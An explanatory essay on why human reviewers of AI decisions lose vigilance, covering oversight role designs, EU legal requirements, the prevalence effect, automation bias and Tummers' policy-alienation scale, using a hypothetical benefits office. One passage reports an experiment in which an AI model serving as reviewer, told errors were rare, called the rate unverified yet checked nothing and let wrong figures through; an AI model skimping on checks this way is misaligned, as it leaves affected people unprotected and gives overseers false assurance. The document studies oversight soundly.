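# How meaningless oversight roles erode human vigilance over deployed AI systems

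## What human reviewers of AI decisions are for

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person, the reviewer, to check an AI system's output and step in when it is wrong. Welfare agencies, police forces, hospitals, lenders and social media companies all rely on it in some form. The oversight role is the reviewer's job as the organisation defines it, including its tasks, authority, workload, and any feedback and accountability. Two organisations with the same software and equally capable reviewers may still get very different checking if only one lets its reviewers change decisions and see the results.

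In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads each claimant's file and recommends that the office pay, reduce or stop the benefit. A reviewer sees 100 of these recommendations a day. Three are wrong, and nothing on her screen marks them. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has at most four and a half minutes per file on average. The office wants scrutiny from her, meaning that she examines each file well enough that she would probably notice a wrong recommendation and act on it. A real agency's error rate may be far higher or lower, but the problem typically involves a few serious mistakes among many sound recommendations.

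### Approving, watching and auditing

What she can do about the three errors depends first on where the office places her in the process. People in the field use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the loop image with a causal test of whether the process would still produce decisions without the person. If it would produce none, the person's role is constitutive, which they compare to a gate. If decisions would continue but the person could have stopped or changed one, the role is corrective, which they compare to a switch.

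Baum and Laux treat the gate and the switch as different in kind, though the two can look similar on screen. An older scale of automation levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, puts a system that acts once a human approves just one step below a system that gives the human a limited time to veto. In the benefits office, the gate means that no claimant's payment changes until the reviewer clicks "approve", so all 100 files wait for her. With the switch, every recommendation takes effect at five o'clock unless she has blocked it. If she falls ill, no payments change under the gate, while under the switch every recommendation takes effect unchecked.

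In a third arrangement, an audit, the recommendations take effect at once and the reviewer reads through the log on Friday. Baum and Laux count this as corrective too, but it comes too late for the decisions in the log, so she can only change how the system treats later files. If the office instead held every decision overnight and released it only after she had looked, she would still be reviewing live despite the delay, because she could act before a claimant lost any money. Baum and Laux also describe an earlier role, in which someone sets limits in advance (say, that the system may never stop a benefit outright) and revises them based on how the system behaves. They expect this to hold up better than case-by-case checking where AI agents act too fast for anyone to follow.

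Approval is the most common arrangement today, but that may soon change. The practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move people to a supervising position as confidence in the systems grew. One, speaking of the energy industry, talked about how to "incrementally release the human". In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors as they read through the chat logs of an AI learning assistant. The researchers expect this kind of after-the-fact review to spread because it scales to large volumes of output.

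By default, a reviewer must approve every file. Baum and Laux conclude that this makes her part of the decision process, and that her click alone doesn't make her an overseer of it. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. One person can hold both roles, and sometimes nobody else is available, but the roles conflict because she has to keep the files moving while distrusting them. They suggest having somebody else look at patterns across many decisions, or adding prompts that show where the reviewer's judgment departs from an independent benchmark. A reviewer who rejects the three wrong files has done everything the claimants could ask of her, whatever her role is called. But 100 recorded approvals are evidence only that someone clicked 100 times, and don't establish that anyone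 oversaw the process.

### Four conditions for catching the three errors

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can reliably reduce risk only if she meets four conditions.

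The first requirement is causal power, which means the reviewer's action must be able to change the outcome. The benefits reviewer has this power if overriding the system's recommendation settles what the claimant receives, but not if every override goes to a supervisor who restores the recommendation by default. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and include broken stop buttons among them. The power need not be total. For a tool that advises a university admissions committee, they think it might be enough that the reviewer can disregard the output and report problems to the supplier.

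The second condition, epistemic access, is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The reviewer has to be able to tell that a file is wrong and know which action would correct it. For that she needs the claimant's documents, not just a name and a risk score, and a working knowledge of benefit rules. Four and a half minutes may or may not be enough time to use them. The order in which she sees information also matters. If she sees the recommendation first, it anchors her judgment and draws her attention to whatever agrees with it, so some researchers would have her reach her own view before the system shows its answer. Baum and Laux point to a slower version of the problem. After a year in the job, she may have learned from the system what a suspicious file looks like, and her judgment is then no longer fully independent of it.

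Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Exhaustion or boredom can take this ability away. In their example, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind is bound to wander, and the oversight fails even though nobody has shirked. The benefits reviewer may be in much the same position after seventy files in a row with nothing wrong in them. Haste also weakens oversight. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI system had graded. Participants often tried to check every one, which left under 15 seconds per answer, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

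The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning the reviewer must want to prevent the harm. She fails it if she is indifferent, if her bonus depends on the number of files she closes, or if she would rather see certain claimants lose their money.

Together, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility on this account, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. If the office gives its reviewer no working override, she therefore isn't morally responsible for a wrong decision issued under her name, even if the organisation chart implies that she is.

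The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and no experiment has shown them to be the right four. Words like "sufficient" and "fitting" leave a lot open, which Sterz and colleagues defend because a factory robot and an admissions tool require each condition to different degrees. They acknowledge that linking particular job features to particular conditions will take much more empirical work, but the links they propose are still useful. Drawing on work psychology, they expect motivation to depend on whether the reviewer has autonomy, gets feedback and sees the task as significant. They think accountability could improve or weaken oversight. A reviewer who must explain herself may read more carefully, but if only overrides require a written report, she may let a doubtful recommendation through to avoid writing one.

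### What European law requires

Many oversight roles exist because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three situations in which an organisation may make such decisions: when they are necessary for a contract, when the law permits them, and when the person explicitly consents. In any other situation, the organisation needs a human in the process.

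This gives the benefits office a strong reason to employ a reviewer and a much weaker one to care how well she reviews. If her involvement is real, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply to it. European data protection authorities saw the loophole early and warned in joint guidelines that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took that line as a starting point for its own guidance in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Calling the system's output a recommendation may not avoid Article 22 either. In the *SCHUFA* case, as Baum and Laux note, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

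The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 deals mainly with design. It requires providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, the reviewer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely. The reviewer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

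*Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the example, the supplier therefore has to build a working override into the software, and the office has to make sure the reviewer is allowed to use it.

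The Act covers two of the four conditions, causal power and epistemic access, fairly thoroughly. Sterz and colleagues found little in it that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law regulates conduct. They also thought it odd that the Act singles out automation bias when exhaustion and low motivation can do as much harm. A reviewer who understands automation bias may still be too bored to read every file. Baum and Laux nonetheless prefer Article 14 to Article 22, because a perfunctory sign-off can satisfy Article 22's wording, while Article 14's phrase "effectively overseen" requires someone able to intervene. Ben Green, who analysed 41 oversight policies from around the world, doubts that people can do what such rules expect of them.

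The AI Act's human oversight duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" in July 2026. The earlier date applies to stand-alone uses such as benefit decisions, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national supervisory structures were running late. They also weakened a general duty on staff knowledge, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The separate requirement for competent reviewers remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. Until the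 new dates, the legal requirements for human review come mostly from the GDPR.

### What regulators count as meaningful

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, addressed the question in September 2025 in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which disclaims any legal interpretation. The paper describes oversight as meaningful when the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and as effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Review that is only a formality is neither. Where reviewers lean heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding on its own and to arrange oversight accordingly. On that view, the benefits office has to look at what its reviewer does with the files, because having a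 reviewer doesn't prove that a human decides.

The EDPS adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues but replaces self-control with agency, meaning that the reviewer can override the system when appropriate. Agency is closer to authority than to attention, so the change shifts the emphasis from the reviewer's state of mind to the organisation's behaviour. The EDPS's examples include Polish job centres, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Another example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and generated debt notices by comparing tax data with welfare recipients' own reports. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices,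 but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, caused by management.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consulted on a draft in March 2025 and published its final guidance on 23 July. The draft puts great weight on whether reviewers can consider facts the algorithm leaves out. Two of its examples could easily be among the three errors in the benefits office: a misplaced comma that turns an ordinary amount into an apparent fraud, and an address field that is blank because the person's address is protected. A reviewer would often spot either one quickly if she may look beyond the data on the screen and contact the claimant when necessary. Under the draft, the decision may still count as solely automated if she has no room for such judgments.

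According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final guidance calls for genuine authority to override, manageable workloads, suitable timing and training. It also calls for continuous monitoring, using measures such as override rates. However, a reviewer who receives mostly sound recommendations should agree with most of them. Time pressure and unclear systems can affect a decision's outcome, according to the authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

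The Dutch data protection authority has pressed the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, on this point. In its policy response to the authority's findings, the Belastingdienst recorded the concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow when its systems selected someone for attention, or that it could not yet show that it did. In a letter dated 8 August, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) listed among its requirements that selection as a risk may have significant consequences for a person only after such intervention.

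### Discretion and three ways of responding to the role

The regulators' language reflects an older idea about public work, that of discretion, which is the room that rules leave an official to decide how to handle a case. Discretion is central to the American political scientist Michael Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. He used "street-level bureaucrats" to mean public employees who deal with citizens directly and have discretion over their cases, such as teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers. Lipsky argued that these people have too many clients, too little time and rules that never quite fit, so they develop routines and shortcuts to get through the day, and these together become the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature intended.

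In the large agencies that issue benefits, permits and fines, software now settles most of the routine cases that officials used to decide. A benefits reviewer does what is left of the caseworker's job. She may never meet a claimant, and she has discretion only where she can override the software. Lipsky observed that people under pressure adapt a job to what they can bear and to what they think it is worth, and that is probably still true of her.

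She might adapt by disengaging, withdrawing attention and effort while keeping the post. She might rubber-stamp, approving outputs without scrutiny, so that the three wrong recommendations are as likely to be approved as the others. The two often go together, but a reviewer whose supervisor has reversed her last ten overrides may care a great deal about the claimants and still approve everything. Or she might resist by overriding the system, working around it, objecting to her managers or refusing the task. Resistance can protect claimants when she directs it at the recommendations that are wrong. If she overrides twenty files a day because she objects to the system itself, she'll catch the three errors only by luck and overturn many sound recommendations.

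## Vigilance and why willing reviewers lose it

Even if the benefits reviewer has full authority, believes in her work and wants to protect claimants, she will probably miss some of the three errors, because people are bad at staying alert for rare events. Psychologists have documented this since the 1940s, mostly in experiments where a correct answer counted and no supervisor reversed it. Participants had little reason to feel powerless, so their failures give a baseline. If a reviewer in a weak role does no worse than that, the weakness of the role doesn't explain her misses.

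### Telling files apart and deciding to act

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out signals from noise, sorts her decisions into four outcomes. Stopping a wrong recommendation is a hit, and approving one is a miss. Stopping a sound recommendation is a false alarm, and approving one is a correct rejection. Her hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations she stops, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones she stops.

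A reviewer can miss a wrong file for two reasons. She may be unable to tell it from a sound one, which is a matter of sensitivity. Or she may have some suspicion but not enough to act, which is a matter of her response criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before she stops a file. (Doctors often use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate, which depends on both.) To calculate sensitivity and the criterion, researchers convert the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into z-scores, their positions on a normal curve in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity is the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate. The criterion is minus half the sum of the two z-scores, so zero means she leans neither way and a positive number means she leans towards approval.

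The table shows how much the criterion matters when errors are rare. The reviewer's sensitivity stays fixed at 2, which is fairly good, and only her criterion changes. The numbers are expected values for 100 files, three of which are wrong.

| Criterion | Errors caught (of 3) | Sound files stopped (of 97) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 2.5 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| 1 (leaning towards approval) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
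| 1.74 (fewest mistakes) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible would catch, on average, fewer than one of the three errors, and she would be right barely more often than a colleague who approves everything unread. Approving so readily makes sense only if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. In a benefits office a miss is usually worse, because it may leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a false alarm may lead to a second look.

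### Mackworth's clock and Wolfe's rare targets

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic experiment on sustained attention in 1948, after the Royal Air Force had asked why radar operators were missing submarines. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. The pointer took a double step twelve times each half-hour, and they had to press a key whenever they saw one. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and did no better after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

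The clock test resembles some oversight roles more than others. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the signals in vigilance experiments disappear quickly, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. Someone watching an AI agent's actions scroll past is in much the same position as Mackworth's participants, and may miss an error after a moment's distraction. The benefits reviewer's files stay available, so her main difficulty is that so few of them are wrong.

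Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues isolated that difficulty in 2005 by asking volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a target and varying only how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rarer is called the prevalence effect.

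Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out which of the two causes is responsible. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2 to 5% of trials, a range that includes the benefits office's 3%. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the biggest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also larger when participants were told after every trial whether they had been right. They mostly hear that they were right to find nothing, which confirms that targets are rare. Few reviewers get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate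 the shift in an office.

Caruso and colleagues describe a leading explanation in which people set two thresholds, one for calling something a target and another for giving up the search, and the rarity of targets affects both. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises research in which, when targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects per image and decided faster that an image was clear. The equivalent in the benefits office would be a reviewer who stops reading at page two and misses the misplaced comma on page five.

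Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half contained cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening. This is among the best evidence that willing people lose vigilance, since the readers were specialists doing work few people would call pointless.

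The problem may be worse than the overall error rate suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of people playing an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They seemed to adjust to the frequency of each kind of item separately. If 3% of benefit recommendations are wrong for twenty different reasons, most of those reasons are each very rare, and the reviewer may look only for the two or three she has seen before.

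### When a machine has looked first

Unlike a person searching a picture, a reviewer also has the system's recommendation and usually a long record of its being right. This creates two further problems. Complacency means monitoring a system less because it has been reliable. Automation bias can affect even a reviewer who has read the whole file: she sees that the address field is blank but accepts the recommendation anyway, assuming the system has already accounted for it. The two problems need different remedies, because making a complacent reviewer open more documents will help only if she then believes what she reads over what the system recommends.

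*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists both problems among the obstacles to overseeing AI agents. It also lists "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to the requests. The paper connects these to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, which is that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in, partly because the operator's skills fade. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

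In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested the applicants' skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters were randomly assigned to work with no AI or with a tool that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or practically perfect. Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their tool was and let them practise with feedback, then scored their last 32 decisions and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The recruiters had the final say on every applicant, so powerlessness can't explain the results.

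The clearest result was that recruiters with the 75% tool spent nine or ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool or no AI, who spent about 20 seconds. Recruiters accepted roughly 74% of the better tool's recommendations and 53% of the weaker one's. Dell'Acqua explains this with a formal economic model in which a person makes an effort only when the machine's signal leaves enough doubt to justify it. A more precise machine leaves fewer doubtful cases, so the model can produce worse joint decisions with a better machine, although it assumes that anyone who makes the effort always gets the answer right.

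The accuracy results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. On right-or-wrong decisions, recruiters with the weaker tool did about one percentage point better than those with the stronger one, a gap that could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted confidence, the gap was about 0.2 points, which was borderline statistically significant. Anyone who accepted every recommendation from the better tool would have been right about 85% of the time, yet the recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time. They must have rejected a good deal of sound advice, which isn't what people do when they stop paying attention. The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time on cases when they expect the AI to be right, but much weaker evidence that an organisation should buy a worse AI.

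A more accurate AI makes each remaining error harder to catch. When errors are rarer, the reviewer needs stronger evidence before she flags one, searches for less time, and is less likely to find anything by reading a given file. The remaining errors may also be more plausible, since developers tend to fix the obvious faults first. The total number of missed errors can still fall. If Wolfe's miss rates held for AI outputs, a reviewer of 1,000 files would miss 35 errors when half the files were wrong and three when 1% were. But she would catch a smaller share of the errors, so she would offer less protection to the few people whose files are wrong.

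### What a visible failure does to attention

If repeated success makes reviewers less attentive, a visible failure should make them more attentive again. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who used an AI coding agent on six short Python tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it contained a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the rest, it contained a silent defect, meaning the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

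Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study recorded an outcome. They resolved 12 of the 24 that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. It would be remarkable if a single success undid the effect of a failure, and the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure in a round (39%) as after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right.

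Their record of how people missed defects is more solid. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, so few were approving the code without trying to check it. In 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five they tested for the wrong risk, and in another five they produced output that exposed the defect but failed to see what it meant. Participants afterwards rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they had missed. An organisation would therefore learn very little from asking reviewers whether they feel sure or from counting their clicks.

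The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they resolved the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. After the researchers showed them their results from the first round, their resolution rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of that gain, and so may suspicion, since one participant said that the results had suggested "a trap in the questions". Another had put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes", which has more to do with motivation than attention.

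### What belief about the error rate does on its own

In people, the belief that errors are rare usually occurs together with boredom and fatigue. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, separated the belief from both by using an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. It checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each and could look up the company filings behind them one line at a time. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each missed error. Under those assumptions, checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

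When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the AI reviewer checked every brief and let no wrong figure through. When they said 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief. It made none at all in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the 40. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In most of those reviews, the AI described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so it missed errors only because it didn't look. The programmers, by contrast, sometimes saw the evidence but misread it.

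This experiment tested one model, not people, and the model was given the costs and largely did the arithmetic. It does show that a false belief about the error rate is enough to cause missed errors, even without tiredness or resentment.

Lijo also formally models how long a worker should check. In the worked example, a defect takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and ten hours are lost if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. While the defect rate is above that threshold, a worker with accurate beliefs still lets through defects in about 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI is, because she checks for less time as it improves. With 3% of files wrong, as in the benefits office, she should spend about 6.3 minutes checking each file under these assumptions, but the reviewer there has at most four and a half.

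The calculation depends on the worker counting those ten hours as her own loss. Lijo notes that the loss often falls on someone else. In the benefits office it falls on the claimant, so the time a reviewer gives to a file also depends on how much she cares about the claimant's loss and whether she thinks she can prevent it.

### A condition for checking a case

A simple condition brings these influences together. It is an illustration, not a model that anyone has fitted to data. A reviewer checks a file properly if

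p × d × (a × v − k) > c

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and d is the chance that a check would find the error. a is the chance that her correction will stand, and v is what a standing correction is worth to her. k is the personal burden of overriding, such as writing a justification or arguing with her supervisor, and c is the effort of checking. She spends c on every file but takes on k only when she finds an error. The example measures v, k and c in minutes of her own time so that they share a unit.

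Let p = 0.03, d = 0.6, v = 200 minutes and c = 3 minutes. The first row of the table describes a reviewer whose corrections always stand and have no downside for her. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Situation | Left side, in minutes | Worth a 3-minute check? |
|---|---|---|
| Every correction stands and overriding is free | 3.6 | Yes |
| Half of her corrections stand | 1.8 | No |
| Each override costs her 50 minutes | 2.7 | No |
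| The AI improves and 1.5% of files are wrong | 1.8 | No |
| Fatigue halves her chance of finding an error | 1.8 | No |

Even the first reviewer is close to the point where she would stop checking. She would stop if she came to believe that fewer than 2.5% of the files were wrong, even with her authority and goodwill intact. Research on attention concerns p and d, while research on alienation concerns a, v and k. A reviewer who feels powerless expects a low a, and one who finds the work meaningless assigns a low v. The effort a check takes, c, depends mostly on the workload and the software, and is not specific to either body of research.

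Three of the rows come to exactly 1.8 minutes. A manager who saw only that a reviewer had stopped reading files couldn't tell whether the AI had improved, the reviewer was exhausted, or a supervisor kept reversing the reviewer's decisions. For the same reason, a high agreement rate in an office with weak reviewers doesn't show that their weakness caused the high rate.

The condition leaves out false alarms and treats a check as all or nothing, although people can skim. It also assumes that reviewers weigh whether a check is worthwhile, when many act out of habit. Its terms are not fully independent either, since someone who cares more about the result may search harder and so raise d. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation can weaken the prevalence effect. Rewards help too, but in the experiments of *Graded prioritisation of targets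 in search*, rarity had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. An organisation that gives its reviewers more authority and better reasons to care should therefore still expect them to miss rare errors.

The explanations imply different ways to restore a reviewer's vigilance. If she has stopped checking because errors seem rare, showing her one should help, at least for the next file or two. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases, work partly on this principle, although *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the prevalence effect as stubborn. If she has stopped because her supervisor reverses her overrides, showing her another error will only remind her that she can't fix it.

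## Policy alienation and how it is measured

A reviewer whose overrides are always reversed may come to feel that the procedure has nothing to do with her. Scholars of public administration call this kind of detachment policy alienation, a professional's psychological disconnection from the policy they have to implement. The Dutch researcher Lars Tummers and his colleagues developed the idea by studying doctors, psychologists, teachers and midwives who had to carry out government reforms. Tummers also built a questionnaire to measure it. They didn't develop the theory with AI oversight in mind, so how well it applies there is an open question.

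### From the factory to the benefits agency

In his doctoral thesis, *Policy Alienation*, Tummers (2012) traces the idea of alienation to Karl Marx. Marx argued in 1844 that factory workers were alienated because they owned neither the means of production nor the things they made, so even a contented worker could be alienated without knowing it. Most later researchers have instead studied how workers feel. In 1959 the American sociologist Melvin Seeman sorted the term's many uses into five: powerlessness, meaninglessness, normlessness (expecting that success will require breaking the rules), social isolation and self-estrangement (working only for something else, such as pay). He defined powerlessness as a person's expectation that his own behaviour can't bring about the outcomes he seeks.

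Robert Blauner, another American sociologist, applied powerlessness, meaninglessness and social isolation to industrial jobs in *Alienation and Freedom* (1964). He compared printers, textile workers, car workers and the operators of automated chemical plants. Alienation was worst on the car assembly line and much milder in the chemical plants, where operators monitored a continuous process and had real responsibility for it. Supervising a machine therefore needn't be alienating. Blauner thought work had more meaning when people made a distinctive product, worked on a large part of it or answered for much of the process. The benefits reviewer's job falls short on all three, because her files look alike, she sees each one for a few minutes, and other people decide how the system works.

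Lipsky also thought street-level work was alienating, because officials deal with only part of a client's problems and have little control over the outcome. But he thought their discretion set them apart from assembly-line workers. An AI system that makes the first judgement may take away much of that discretion.

In *Policy alienation of public professionals*, Tummers, Bekkers and Steijn (2009) applied the concept of alienation to policies rather than jobs. They studied a 2004 Dutch decree that tightened the rules on disability benefits, which about a tenth of the workforce received. The benefits agency had to re-examine more than 325,000 people, and 110,000 lost their benefits. Insurance physicians assessed each claimant's medical condition, and labour experts used their reports to work out which jobs the claimant could still do. About 240 physicians called for a strike.

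The researchers relied on documents and seven interviews, so they could describe alienation but not measure how common it was. In a professional association's survey of 98 of the physicians, 52% thought it appropriate to change the conditions for people already on benefits, 48% did not, and 63% felt they had less autonomy than they should. One physician had felt constrained at first but told the researchers that this was no longer a problem. A survey at that point might have missed the earlier alienation.

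The labour experts Tummers describes were in a position closer to an AI reviewer's. They searched a database of more than 7,000 job descriptions for work that a claimant could do. A new version of the software in 2001 gave them more room for judgement. After the decree, however, managers under pressure for results pushed them to find more and better-paid jobs for each claimant, which lowered the claimant's official level of disability. The researchers concluded that labour experts were turning into "screen-level bureaucrats". The job had become less flexible even though the software allowed more judgement, so an organisation can't tell how much freedom its reviewers have just by looking at what the software lets them do.

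### Five dimensions and 23 statements

The 2009 study divided policy alienation into three dimensions: powerlessness, meaninglessness and conflict between the demands of the policy, the managers, the profession and the clients. Tummers later saw such conflicts mainly as an effect of alienation. He kept the other two dimensions and divided them into five narrower ones. The questionnaire measures these with statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

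Strategic powerlessness is a perceived lack of influence over the policy's content. A typical statement is "In my opinion, professionals had too little power to influence the policy". Tactical powerlessness concerns how the professional's own organisation introduces the policy ("Professionals were not listened to over the introduction of the policy in my organization"). Managers can reduce it by consulting staff or including them in working groups. Operational powerlessness is a lack of discretion in applying the policy to individual cases ("Working with the policy feels like a harness in which I cannot easily move").

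Societal meaninglessness is the perception that the policy doesn't achieve its goals for society. Professionals rate their agreement with statements such as "Overall, I think that the policy leads to [goal]". Client meaninglessness is the perception that the policy does nothing for the people the professional serves ("The policy is contributing to the welfare of my clients"). These statements are worded positively, so researchers reverse the scores and count disagreement as alienation.

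In a later article also called *Policy alienation of public professionals*, Tummers (2012) explains how he built the scale. He wrote ten statements for each dimension and, after interviewing 21 experts, kept the best six for each. He then sent the survey to 1,800 psychiatrists, psychologists and psychotherapists in the Netherlands, and 478 replied. They were working under a 2008 reform that replaced payment per session with a standard rate for each disorder. In an earlier survey, about 90% of such professionals had wanted to abandon the reform.

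Tummers used principal components analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer alike, to remove statements that didn't fit. The final scale has 23 statements: three for strategic powerlessness, six each for tactical and operational powerlessness, and four each for societal and client meaninglessness. Researchers repeat the four societal statements for each goal of the policy. Answers within each dimension were reasonably consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.74 for strategic powerlessness to 0.91 for client meaninglessness. The statements are templates, so a researcher could replace "the policy" with "the AI system" or "my review".

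The overall score is the average of powerlessness and meaninglessness, which are averages of their narrower dimensions. People with different problems can therefore get the same overall score. A benefits reviewer who scores 4.5 on powerlessness and 1.5 on meaninglessness gets an overall 3, and so does a colleague with the opposite scores. More authority might help the reviewer who feels powerless, but it would do little for the colleague who sees no point in the work.

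### Which dimensions predict willingness

In *Explaining the willingness of public professionals to implement new policies*, Tummers (2011) used the same 478 responses to find out which dimensions predict a professional's willingness to implement the payment reform. He measured willingness with five statements on topics such as making time for the reform or helping to introduce it.

| Dimension | Average score (1 to 5) | Correlation with willingness | Coefficient with all five included |
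|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic powerlessness | 3.75 | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Tactical powerlessness | 3.60 | −0.25 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Operational powerlessness | 3.48 | −0.38 | −0.15 |
| Societal meaninglessness | 3.84 | −0.59 | −0.39 |
| Client meaninglessness | 4.28 | −0.51 | −0.16 |

The last column comes from a regression that also controls for sex, age, occupation and management position. Among professionals who are alike on the model's other variables, those who score one standard deviation higher on societal meaninglessness have a predicted willingness 0.39 standard deviations lower. The full model explains 41% of the variance in willingness.

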